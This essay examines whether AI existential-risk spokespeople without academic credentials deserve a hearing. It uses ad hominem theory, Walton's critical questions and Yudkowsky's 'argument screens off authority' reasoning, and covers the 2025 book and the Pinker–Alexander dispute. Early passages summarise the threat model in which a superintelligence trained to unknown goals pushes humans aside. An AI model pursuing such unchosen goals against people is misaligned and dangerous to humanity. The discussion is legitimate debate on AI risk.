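# Credential and expertise challenges to AI risk spokespeople from outside academia

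## The spokespeople and the three charges against them

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or permanently end human control over the future. Most of the people who first warned the general public about it held no post in a computer science department. The best known left school after eighth grade, another is a philosopher, and a third is a psychiatrist. Much of their early writing appeared on blogs. Critics have treated these backgrounds as a reason to discount the warning. The usual reply is that readers should judge an argument apart from its author.

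The argument starts with the fact that several companies are trying to build superintelligence, a system that outperforms people at almost every mental task. Their engineers cannot write goals into such a system directly. Training leaves it with whatever goals happened to produce good results along the way, and nobody can yet inspect those goals reliably. A system with different goals from ours and far greater abilities might then push humans aside, much as humans have pushed aside other species, mostly without malice. People who take this argument seriously disagree about the odds. The blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, according to Steven Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hold that extinction is almost certain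 if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques.

Those techniques belong to machine learning, the branch of AI behind today's chatbots. Its practitioners set up a very large formula, the model, whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, the parameters, instead of writing rules for a program to follow. Then they train the model. The computer compares the model's output with examples, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes those changes and repeats the cycle an enormous number of times. This procedure is called gradient descent. A review in India's World, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes it in lay terms: engineers tweak trillions of parameters until something useful comes out, and nobody understands what goes on inside. Much of the daily work of research consists of choosing the data, finding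 out why a training run failed and measuring the finished model on tests. Hands-on experience means having done some of this work.

Peer review is how researchers vet one another's work before publication. A journal editor or conference committee sends a manuscript to a few specialists, usually anonymous, who check the methods and whether the conclusions follow, then recommend accepting, revising or rejecting it. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and many post their papers online before review. Workshop papers and chapters in edited books typically get a lighter review, and blog posts get none. A paper that passes review may still be wrong, but an outsider can infer that some people who know the subject read it and found no sufficient reason to reject it.

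In the early 2000s neither institution had an obvious place for someone worried about superintelligence. Machine learning researchers worked on narrow tasks such as reading handwriting or filtering spam, and they judged papers largely by results, which a paper about an unbuilt machine could not report. The idea had appeared in academia by 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines, but hardly anyone made a career of it. The people who did tended to find one another online. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a hostile review for the *New Statesman*, Watkins (2025) traces Yudkowsky's route from a popular book about transhumanism (the movement to extend human abilities and lifespans by technology) and the science fiction of Vernor Vinge to "post-humanist" message boards, and then to an essay called "Coding a Transhuman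 AI". According to Watkins, the essay won him enough collaborators to found an institute. Private donors supported it, including the investor Peter Thiel early on, and none of these steps required the approval of a hiring committee or a referee.

### Who they are

Yudkowsky was born in Chicago in 1979. He left school after eighth grade because of chronic health problems, according to Kevin Roose's September 2025 profile in the *New York Times*, which DT Next also carried. Watkins, drawing on Yudkowsky's autobiographical writing, instead describes a burnout at age eleven. Both accounts agree that he attended neither high school nor college and taught himself computer science. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, initially to build a superhuman AI. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit now based in Berkeley, California.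 Yudkowsky came to think that such a system could be very hard to control and possibly deadly. Transformer's *Book Review* says this turn made him a tragic figure, because his warnings about the power of AI also excited some of the people who went on to build it.

Most of his influence came through writing for general readers. He wrote hundreds of blog posts on reasoning and science, founded the forum LessWrong in 2009 and published a very long Harry Potter fan fiction that teaches scientific method. In 2023 he argued in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre.

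Soares, his co-author and MIRI's president, has a more ordinary CV. He earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and economics at George Washington University in 2011, worked at Microsoft and Google, and left Google for MIRI in 2014. He was its executive director from 2015 until 2023, when MIRI shifted its emphasis from technical research towards warning policymakers and the public.

Nick Bostrom is an outsider to machine learning but not to academia. He holds a doctorate in philosophy from the London School of Economics, and he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and directed it until it closed in 2024. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave AI risk its first wide readership among scientists and executives, and drew in part on Yudkowsky's ideas.

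Others have more unusual backgrounds. Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten* and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast that the AI Futures Project released in April 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a detailed newsletter on AI news, has a mathematics degree from Columbia and is in the hall of fame of the card game Magic: The Gathering. Connor Leahy helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that trained and released open language models, before starting the AI safety company Conjecture.

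### Three different complaints

"They have no credentials" can mean that a person has no degree, has no peer-reviewed papers, or has never worked on machine learning systems. Critics often treat these as the same charge, but they are separate facts, and the four most prominent writers differ in which ones apply to them.

| | No degree | No publication record | No hands-on experience |
|---|---|---|---|
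| Eliezer Yudkowsky | True | Partly true: book chapters and workshop papers, few refereed articles | True of machine learning |
| Nate Soares | False: bachelor's in computer science and economics | Partly true: a philosophy journal article, some conference and workshop papers | True of machine learning, though he was a software engineer |
| Nick Bostrom | False: doctorate in philosophy | False of philosophy, largely true of machine learning | True |
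| Scott Alexander | False: qualified in medicine | True of AI | True |

Only Yudkowsky is open to all three charges. Bostrom has a degree, so a critic of his credentials has to argue that it is in the wrong subject. That is a different complaint, and defending it requires first saying what the right subject is. The charge of lacking hands-on experience clearly applies to Bostrom but not to Leahy.

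Writers often mention a spokesperson's lack of schooling in passing, for colour. The science journalist John Horgan did so in 2016, in the introduction to an interview for Scientific American, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Yudkowsky "never attended college", Horgan wrote, and his essays "exude the arrogance of the autodidact, edges undulled by formal education". In the same passage, Horgan called him "a stubbornly original theorist of intelligence" and credited one of his essays with helping him grasp Bayes's theorem, or at least feel that he had. He presented Yudkowsky as a clever man with preposterous beliefs, and his other example was Francis Collins, a geneticist who then directed the US National Institutes of Health and who believes in the resurrection of Jesus. The missing degree explained something about Yudkowsky's manner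 for Horgan, but it cannot have been why he found the beliefs preposterous, since he thought the same of beliefs held by the highly credentialed Collins.

Watkins went further in October 2025, writing that Yudkowsky "is not, however, a serious person". His portrait of Yudkowsky includes the early end of his schooling, the message boards, the fan fiction and the company he keeps. But Watkins never argues that Yudkowsky's lack of schooling makes his warning false. He argues that Yudkowsky's real subject is the fear of death, and near the end he writes, "I can't tell you if AI will one day kill us all". Even if the portrait is accurate, it doesn't help a reader judge whether superintelligence is dangerous.

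The complaint that they have not published is false as stated. Yudkowsky wrote two chapters of a 2008 Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophic risks, one of which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discuss in their standard undergraduate textbook on AI. He also wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI with Bostrom for a 2014 Cambridge handbook and co-authored papers at workshops of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Soares has an article on decision theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*. But they lack a body of work in the journals and main conferences where machine learning researchers test one another's claims. (The quality of MIRI's papers is a separate question.) The biography on the *Eliezer Yudkowsky* page of his publisher, Hachette Book Group, calls him "one of the founding researchers of the field of AGI alignment" (AGI, artificial general intelligence,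 is AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks). It supports this description with lists from *Time* and the *New York Times*, so the credentials it cites come from journalists.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the website of Mechanize, the company where they work. They write that critics tell them their work will destroy the world, but that when they try to answer, they find "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that the whole AI safety community stands behind. They chose to respond to the 2025 book because Yudkowsky is the community's "central figure". Their complaint is more about the literature than about Yudkowsky's credentials, but it does show that a million words of blog posts lack something peer review normally supplies, a fixed statement of the claim that opponents can attack and defenders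 have to stand by. The writers have an interest in the outcome, and say so in their opening lines.

Working roboticists and AI researchers have complained about the spokespeople's lack of hands-on experience, which has little to do with schooling. Rodney Brooks, whose company Rethink Robotics made the factory robot Baxter, wrote in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) of "high profile people who are in tech but not AI". He advised them to relax because they misunderstood both the nature of recent progress and how far machines still were from having intentions of their own. A Motherboard writer, who had already argued that Elon Musk was almost certainly wrong about AI, approvingly called the essay an "internet suplex". In a 2017 interview, reproduced in the blog post *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017), Brooks was asked about Musk. He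 also brought up the physicist Stephen Hawking and the Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees, and said of such people that "they don't work in AI themselves". Those who do, he said, know how hard it is to get anything to work well enough to sell.

Hawking and Rees had about as many academic honours as a scientist can collect, so Brooks could not fault their degrees or papers. He argued instead that people who have never struggled to make a real system work overestimate how quickly systems will improve. The remarks about schooling offer no such mechanism. Brooks's argument is an empirical claim that could prove wrong. He made it in 2017, before AI agents could take over hours of a programmer's work, as they now do, and practitioners' sense of difficulty at the time was based on the methods they had.

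Lay readers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book have made the same point about them. Neither trains, debugs or evaluates the frontier models the book is about, so their claims can seem like armchair theorizing. One broadly sympathetic reader said that this does not invalidate their arguments, but that it left him unsure how far to trust premises he could not check. His worry is milder than Brooks's and perhaps more common.

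People also use the same inference to support those who dismiss the risk. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) opens with LeCun's more than forty years in the field and his Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, then reports his view that extinction fears are wrong and "extremely destructive". This framing encourages readers to give his opinion weight because of who he is. Readers who do so need to account for the Turing laureates who take the opposite view.

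Some hostile commentary resembles a credential challenge but does not concern competence. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, with a public note saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining research, the first and largest stage of training a model, so Brooks's objection did not apply to him. Eight days later, in the long essay *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, the software engineer Duncan (2026) acknowledged that background, calling it "engine-room work", but focused on the community around the warning. To weigh the warning, he wrote, "we need to understand the people who are making it". The essay goes through that community's rituals, sexual mores, funding and splinter groups, all of which may bear on whom to trust.

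Alexander's quarrel with Pinker that same month was also not about competence, though both men wrote as if reputations were at stake. Alexander challenged Pinker, a cognitive psychologist, to a public debate and accused him of saying, or helping others to say, that people fear AI because they are male, that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy, and that they are paranoid. He did not accuse Pinker of attacking anyone's degrees or papers. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker denied calling Alexander names, stood by "preposterous" as a description of most doom scenarios, and said that attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person. When Pinker returned to the subject in November, he introduced Alexander as a "psychiatrist and blogger extraordinaire", apparently as a compliment.

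### How the press received the 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025 and became a bestseller. It is a fair test of how much credentials matter to reviewers, because its authors made an extreme claim to a general audience under their own names.

The labels journalists gave the two men varied a good deal. Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, a news report for Semafor, called them "AI researchers". *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, a review in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, called Yudkowsky a "philosopher and computer scientist", though he has no degree in either field. The subheading of The Spectator Australia's *The end is nigh* (2025) used a less expert-sounding label, "Two AI aficionados". Most readers will never look up either man's education, so they will take a label like these as evidence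 of whether he has credentials.

The Spectator Australia review has a subheading about "third-rate sci-fi, low-grade tech analysis and bad geopolitical assessment", yet it opens with reasons why readers cannot ignore Yudkowsky as they would most people who scream that the sky is falling. He was among the first to take superintelligence seriously, he helped introduce the founders of Google DeepMind to their first funder, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly credited his influence. Such influence on important people, which here takes the place of a degree, is a reason to pay attention to him but only a weak reason to think he is right.

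Several unfavourable reviews focus on the book itself rather than its authors' qualifications. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, asks in her second sentence whether readers should take the book seriously, but the only qualifications she then questions are her own. She complains that the book is "significantly less coherent" than the authors' earlier writing, that some examples do not quite make sense and that some premises are only half explained. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, written for the national security site Lawfare, Kraus (2025) built his assessment around open questions in the argument. Transformer's reviewer thought the book ought to be a wake-up call but found it a chore to read. The Review-Journal's critic called the projected results terrifying but "not all equally convincing".

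A year after the book's publication, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's user name) and Sabien (2026) described its reception in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They listed praise from the television host Whoopi Goldberg, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the Turing laureate Yoshua Bengio, and noted that a congressman had held the book up in the chambers of Congress. Of the three, only Bengio's praise would count as an endorsement by a peer in machine learning.

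Yudkowsky's standing raised the expectations of at least one disappointed reader. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes looking forward to the book because its lead author was "the founder of AI safety" and had more than twenty years in the field. The reviewer expected him to explain in detail how modern systems work, why advanced versions could endanger humanity and why current safety efforts are likely to fail, but found the book vague, with "a completely abstract argument".

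## When criticism of the speaker bears on the claim

A critic argues ad hominem, Latin for "to the person", by citing a fault in the speaker as a reason not to accept the speaker's claim. An insult is ad hominem in this sense only if the critic draws a conclusion about the claim from it. Horgan's remark about the arrogance of the autodidact was rude, but he drew no conclusion about AI from it.

Logic textbooks usually class ad hominem arguments as a fallacy of relevance. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, sets out the three kinds they recognise. In the abusive kind, the critic names some fault of character or intellect, and in the circumstantial kind, the critic traces the speaker's opinion to self-interest or dogmatic bias. In the *tu quoque* ("you too"), a person accused of bad behaviour replies that the accuser has behaved the same way. Hitchcock thinks the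 textbooks are wrong, as his title indicates. Douglas Walton, a philosopher who catalogued the patterns of everyday argument, thought that some criticism of speakers is fair and some isn't. If he is right, according to another article in Scientific American, the fair kind ought to persuade us. The public seems less forgiving, since Garssen and two colleagues found in experiments that people consistently judge direct personal attacks unreasonable.

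The abusive category is unhelpful here because it groups attacks on intellect with attacks on character. Critics who attack a speaker's competence are saying that the speaker wouldn't know. Those who attack motive are saying that the speaker gains something if you believe the claim, and those who attack character are saying that the speaker is dishonest, reckless or otherwise unfit to be trusted. People who consult experts in their work check for roughly the same things. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, cites interviews in which Australian ministers, advisers and civil servants described how they chose researchers to consult. They wanted competence, integrity and benevolence, by which they meant commitment to the policy reform agenda. Benevolence in this sense comes close to meaning that the expert agreed with them.

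Attacks on motive were common in the autumn of 2026. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists three motives that commentators had ascribed to AI companies that warn about their own products: advertising the product's power, distracting the public from present harms, and securing rules that shut out smaller competitors. One of his replies is that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed. Timing is a good test of any such charge, because a motive that someone acquired after forming an opinion can't explain why he formed it, though it may explain why he kept it. Yudkowsky does well on this test, since he came to his warning while running an institute he had founded to build a superhuman AI.

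Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, responds to critics who said that following the money discredits AI safety. He grants that well-funded groups promote the warning and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism, then turns to the motives of the industry insiders and political groups who were spreading the accusation. Those motives are worth reporting, but citing them to defend the warning is a *tu quoque*. If both sides have money behind them, a reader should discount both sides' word and judge the arguments.

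Duncan's essay is mostly about character, and it gives a reason why character should count. He writes in his subtitle that the rationalist community's history matters "now that its alumni are asking for public trust on AI". People who ask for trust invite questions about whether they deserve it. But the history has to be their own, because a community's worst episodes reveal little about a member who took no part in them. History also doesn't help readers assess an argument whose steps they can check without trusting anyone.

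### Walton's questions for an expert

An appeal to expert opinion concludes that a claim is plausibly true because an expert in the relevant field asserts it. Walton calls such arguments defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable to accept the conclusion until someone gives a reason not to. He uses an example from the philosopher John Pollock to show two kinds of reason. If an object looks red to you, you may conclude that it is red. If someone then proves that the object is white, that is a rebutter, a reason to think your conclusion false. If someone points out that a red lamp is shining on the object, that is an undercutter. It removes your reason for thinking the object is red, but the object may still be red, since red things also look red in red light.

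Showing that a speaker is incompetent removes a reason to believe the claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false.

Walton proposed six critical questions for testing an appeal to an expert, which *Expert authority and ad verecundiam arguments* (2010) lists. In slightly plainer words:

1. Expertise: how credible is this person as an expert?
2. Field: is the person an expert in the field that the claim belongs to?
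3. Opinion: what did the person actually assert, and does it imply the claim?
4. Trustworthiness: is the person personally reliable?
5. Consistency: does the claim agree with what other experts assert?
6. Backup evidence: does the assertion rest on evidence?

Asking one of these questions shifts the burden of proof to whoever cited the expert, who must then answer it or the appeal loses its weight. Walton makes an exception for trustworthiness in his formal model. A critic who doubts an expert's honesty must offer some evidence, because otherwise anyone could discredit an expert just by expressing doubt.

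Credentials help to answer Walton's questions about expertise and field, but not his questions about what the person asserted, whether other experts agree, or what evidence there is. A critic who objects only that Yudkowsky has no degree has therefore asked one of these questions, perhaps two. Walton concludes that people do better to question experts than to accept or reject them on trust alone.

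### Weak testimony and failed arguments

Critics use "they have no credentials" to support two quite different conclusions. In the modest version, the critic only wants to lower the value of the speaker's word:

1. The speaker asks you to accept a claim on their word, because you cannot check the reasons yourself.
2. A person's word on a technical matter is good evidence only if that person is probably competent in it.
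3. Degrees, refereed papers and hands-on work are the usual marks of competence, and the speaker lacks them.
4. Nothing else shows that the speaker is competent.
5. So the speaker's word is weak evidence for the claim.

This argument can be sound, and sensible people use it whenever a stranger offers them medical advice. The fourth premise is the most open to attack, since competent people without credentials tend to have other evidence of their competence, such as predictions that came true or specialists who seek out their opinion. A defender who can point to such evidence may reject the conclusion without disputing the claims about the speaker's education. Even when every premise is true, the argument doesn't show that the speaker is wrong. If a stranger with no medical training tells you that a mole looks cancerous, you have learned very little about whether the mole is dangerous or harmless.

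In the strong version, the critic wants to dispose of the argument as well:

1. The speaker lacks the usual marks of competence.
2. The speaker has given an argument for the claim.
3. So the argument fails, or at any rate nobody need read it.

A speaker's lack of credentials doesn't imply that their argument fails. The critic would also need to show that every argument from people without credentials is bad, and a single good one refutes that. In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras without a degree, mailed pages of theorems to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy, and many of them were new and correct.

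"Nobody need read it" is easier to defend, because it is a claim about how to spend time. But it still assumes that readers have far more arguments than they can read, and that arguments from people without credentials are so rarely good that skipping them all is the best policy. Roughly, an argument is worth reading when *p* × *v* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that it is good, *v* is the value of reading it if it is good, and *c* is the value of what the reader would otherwise do with the time. Suppose a mathematician receives a hundred amateur proofs a year, each takes three hours to check, and one in ten thousand is right. Reading them all would take her 300 hours a year and turn up a correct proof about once a century, so she is right to leave them unopened. Ramanujan is a famous exception, but he doesn't show that her policy is wrong, because people have forgotten the many letters that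 mathematicians rightly threw away.

Those numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured *p* for uncredentialed writing about AI. The available evidence on credentialed experts is unflattering. Walton reports a claim by David Freedman, whose 2010 book collects experts' mistakes, that about two thirds of the findings published in leading medical journals turned out to be wrong. He also reports the philosopher Moti Mizrahi's view that experts are only slightly more accurate than chance. People without credentials may do even worse. But credentials are useful as a filter only if there is a gap in accuracy between the two groups, and a critic can't just assume that it is large.

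*p* also changes once competent readers have opened a letter and found it interesting, because the low success rate for unopened letters no longer applies to it. Russell and Norvig discuss one of Yudkowsky's chapters in their textbook, and Bengio praised the 2025 book, so *p* should be higher for Yudkowsky than for a random blogger. Although some readers will disagree, I don't think *v* alone can make a warning of extinction worth reading when it is very probably wrong, because any crank can raise *v* by threatening a bigger catastrophe.

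The time it takes to check an argument also matters. In a passage from "Rule Thinkers In, Not Out", reprinted on the quotation page *Steven Pinker*, Alexander argued for reading unreliable people. He wrote that if half of a thinker's arguments are false, a reader should hope the mistakes are glaring, because then it takes little time to throw them out. His example was Pinker, whom some readers had stopped respecting because of his views on AI. The advice suits short arguments with visible flaws much better than a book-length case, where the weak premise may take days to find and a busy reader has more reason to look for a credential or a good review first.

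Someone who hasn't had time to read an argument can say so and offer no opinion of it, but can't call it refuted. A reviewer or professor who chooses to write about the argument doesn't have that excuse, because they have already decided to spend time on it.

### Five hard cases

Alexander estimates the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three. A reader who sees only that number can't check it and has to rely on Alexander's testimony, so the modest argument applies in full and it is fair to ask what makes Alexander good at such estimates. In the satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) quotes Pinker's description of these probabilities as "moods with decimal points". That is a different and less personal objection, since it would apply equally to a Turing Award winner's estimate.

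Now take a deductive argument. If anyone builds a superintelligence with present techniques, its goals will differ from ours; a superintelligence whose goals differ from ours will kill everyone; so if anyone builds one with present techniques, everyone will die. The conclusion follows from the premises whoever states them, and nothing about Yudkowsky's schooling could change that. Both premises are open to dispute, however, and a reader who accepts one of them only because Yudkowsky asserts it is relying on his word again. (Probability theory gives a more exact account of how much a speaker's authority still matters to someone who has the argument.)

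Claims about how neural networks train fall in between. Most readers cannot check whether training leaves a model with goals that its engineers didn't choose, so it counts against Yudkowsky and Soares that they have never trained a model. But a reader can ask people who have, which is Walton's consistency question. If those engineers agree with the claim, the reader can accept it on their word, and Yudkowsky and Soares's inexperience no longer matters. If the engineers disagree, that inexperience is a reason to side with them, at least about systems they have worked on. Inexperience is a weaker reason when the claim concerns machines that nobody has built.

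Policy demands combine different kinds of claims. Yudkowsky's proposal for a worldwide halt, enforced if necessary by bombing a rogue data centre, rests on a claim about AI, a prediction about how governments would react to such a threat, and a judgement that the risk of war is worth running. A doctorate in machine learning would help with the first but hardly at all with the others. Motive and character matter more here than in the other cases, especially if the policy would give power or money to the person proposing it, because voters would then be trusting that person's future conduct, which they can't check by reading an argument.

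The last case is a speaker introduced as a leading expert. Whoever makes the introduction offers the credentials as evidence, so a critic who examines them is answering the case as presented. Walton notes that people are reluctant to question experts, because an expert's standing creates a halo and makes the questioner look presumptuous. Sceptics of AI risk get such introductions too. Lehmann (2026) puts her guest's experience in the headline, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, Shermer (2026) introduces Pinker as a Harvard professor of psychology, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and twice a Pulitzer finalist. Shermer asks, among other questions, whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, and a psychologist can help answer that. But none of these honours is in machine learning, so a listener who would put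 Walton's field question to Bostrom should also put it to Pinker.

### Pinker and Alexander

Alexander began his public challenge to Pinker on 20 September 2026 by complaining that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous". In another post he listed attacks that he said Pinker had made or boosted. The list included the remarks about men, unconventional lives and paranoia, as well as the charges that people worried about AI risk are insensitive to those who fear nearer-term harms from AI and should be laughed out of the room.

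Pinker replied six days later that he had never publicly criticised Alexander, let alone called him "paranoid" or a "weird moron", and that Alexander was taking criticism of a set of claims personally. He declined to debate as a spectator sport but said he admired Alexander immensely. His first example of a preposterous scenario was the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips. He had a point about the vocabulary, because Alexander had conflated "preposterous", which can describe a scenario, with "paranoid", which describes only people.

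But Alexander had complained about what Pinker said of "us", and Pinker answered mainly about what he had said of "you". Both men could be right. A passage of Pinker's that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes is more useful for settling the matter, and the blogger who posted it called Pinker harsh while largely agreeing with him. Much of it is about ideas. Pinker says that discussions of AI existential risk are "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI and other sources of knowledge. He then says that the people who hold them share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.)

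He describes a habit of piling one dubious assumption on another in a long chain of abstract reasoning. This criticizes a group's competence, and it becomes criticism of the claim when someone applies it to a particular argument. If an argument has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent. A defender can reply by showing that the argument has fewer steps, or steps that are more likely to be true. The parenthetical remark about membership can't be answered this way, because it is guilt by association and adds nothing to the case.

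So Pinker is a little too kind to himself when he says he attacks only ideas. But Alexander's list is much harsher than this passage, in which Pinker mentions neither sex nor lifestyle nor paranoia. The charge about men probably comes from a 2015 essay for the website Edge, where Pinker argued that AI dystopias project an alpha-male psychology onto intelligence. His substantive point was that a system can be clever without wanting to dominate anyone, and he added a guess about why some people miss this. The guess is a mild ad hominem, but the point does not depend on it, and it falls well short of saying that people fear AI only because they are male. As for the posts that Alexander accused Pinker of boosting, someone who shares a personal attack bears some responsibility for spreading it, but Alexander's wording did not distinguish sharing an attack from making one.

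Alexander's own reply was openly personal. In October, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and said he would enjoy reading Pinker's words back to him on a stage and watching him squirm. This differed somewhat from his earlier position, when he told readers that respect was the wrong thing to feel or withhold where Pinker was concerned. To his credit, he promised to address Pinker's arguments before attacking his honour, and he began with them.

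Pinker had objected that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity of power that can increase without limit, when any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent again, and that his case needs nothing more than this. He added that Pinker himself had written well about *g*, the general factor behind the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests, and that researchers have found something similar in rats and other animals. John Locke used "ad hominem" for this move, in which one presses an opponent with the consequences of what the opponent already accepts. It involves no attack on anybody. (Alexander also went through Pinker's past forecasts about AI.)

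In November Pinker published a much longer essay. Its first part was headed "Really? Really?", the words Alexander had wanted to put to him on stage. He opened by quoting the passage of *AI 2027* in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and noted that its authors' median dates were later than 2027. This is criticism of the text, and readers can check it against the original. In the same essay, according to Robbins, he called concern for the suffering of machines "depraved". The word describes the concern, but it is a moral judgement, and people who have that concern could hardly avoid taking it personally.

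## The reply that arguments stand apart from credentials

Yudkowsky defended judging arguments apart from their authors in his 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, now on the site Read the Sequences. He uses probability theory to argue that someone who fully understands an argument has very little left to learn from the standing of the person who made it. He has no degree, so he stood to gain from this conclusion, but the reasoning is short enough for readers to check.

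### From the geologist to the formula

Yudkowsky compares two situations. In the first, a man named Arthur hears two surprising statements about rocks, with no reasons given for either. He thinks the one from Barry, a famous geologist, is 90 per cent likely to be true, and the one from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes, 10 per cent. In the second, David and Ernie each make a surprising statement about physics and explain it as well as they can. David's explanation is detailed and has references, while Ernie's involves several leaps of faith. Arthur again gives David's statement 90 per cent and Ernie's 10 per cent.

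So far authority and argument look like equally good evidence. Arthur then asks for the information he is missing. Barry and Charles both give full technical cases, which are equally good and have references that check out. David and Ernie turn out to have much the same credentials, whether strong or weak. Barry now has at best a small advantage over Charles, while David keeps a large one over Ernie. Arthur still wanted to hear the arguments after he knew who was speaking, but once he knew the arguments, the credentials hardly mattered.

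To explain the difference, Yudkowsky describes a garden sprinkler that runs for 10 per cent of the night and, while it is running, leaves the pavement slippery 90 per cent of the time. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9 per cent. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90 per cent, and also learning that it is night doesn't change it, because night makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler. In the language of probability, the sprinkler screens off the night. To work this out, you need to know how the facts are connected as well as the figures of 90 and 9 per cent.

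For argument and authority, Yudkowsky proposes this chain of causes:

truth → quality of the argument → expert's belief

True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts who meet those arguments tend to accept them. When you hear that an expert believes something, you infer that good arguments probably exist, and from this that the claim is probably true. If you can see for yourself how good the argument is, you don't need the first inference. In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given":

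P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

In a chain like this one, the joint probability of the claim's truth or falsity, the argument and the expert's opinion is P(truth) × P(argument | truth) × P(expert | argument). To find how likely the claim is given the argument and the expert's opinion, you compare this product for a true claim with the product for a false one. The last factor is the same in both because the expert reacts only to the argument, so it cancels. Once you know the argument, the expert's opinion therefore doesn't change the probability that the claim is true.

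In his next essay, "Hug the Query", Yudkowsky advises looking for evidence as near as possible to the question. Anyone who compared reputations before 1903 would have sided with Lord Kelvin, an eminent physicist who had no faith in heavier-than-air flight, against the Wright brothers, who made bicycles. Someone able to follow the Wrights' calculations could have compared them with Kelvin's, if he had any, and worried much less about reputations. Someone who watched the plane fly had closer evidence still and didn't need the calculations. Yudkowsky applies this advice to accusations of bias as well as to credentials, and says it is better to argue about physics than about which side is more rational.

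The example makes the reply look a little stronger than it is, because Yudkowsky chose it knowing who was right. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, also had calculations, as well as a War Department grant, and his aeroplane fell into the Potomac twice in late 1903. AI risk also has no safe equivalent of watching the plane fly, because people who saw a superintelligence take over would learn the answer too late to use it. Experiments on current models are the closest substitute, and they are much more relevant than anyone's CV. But researchers disagree about how far the results apply to more capable systems, so a reader still needs an argument for applying them.

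### How much authority is left over

Near the end of his essay, Yudkowsky concedes that in practice readers can never completely eliminate reliance on authority. A good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and hearing the evidence a lesser authority considered doesn't make up for what he didn't know. It is also very hard to turn an argument into pure mathematics, and judging the strength of an informal step may take intuitions that come only with thirty years of experience. Yudkowsky's example is E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote a standard work on Bayesian probability. If Jaynes and Yudkowsky made the same statement about the subject, he says, you should give Jaynes's slightly more credence. But a strong enough argument easily outweighs this advantage. Yudkowsky writes that "algebra trumps authority", which is why he has a minor erratum in one of Jaynes's books.

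He also assumes throughout that Arthur knows enough to follow the technical arguments. If Arthur doesn't, the arguments are "just impressive noises" to him, and how much he believes them will depend on who makes them.

Most readers of a book about AI can check some steps of its argument but have to take others on trust, so the speaker's standing can matter a lot to them. Suppose an argument has five independent steps, all of which must be true. A reader checks three and finds that they hold. The other two are too technical to check, so the reader gives each a probability of 0.9 if the speaker is an expert and 0.6 if the speaker is an outsider. The reader would then give the argument a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 chance of holding if it came from the expert and a 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 chance if it came from the outsider, even if the wording were identical.

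| Steps the reader has checked | Chance that the argument holds, from an expert | Chance that it holds, from an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

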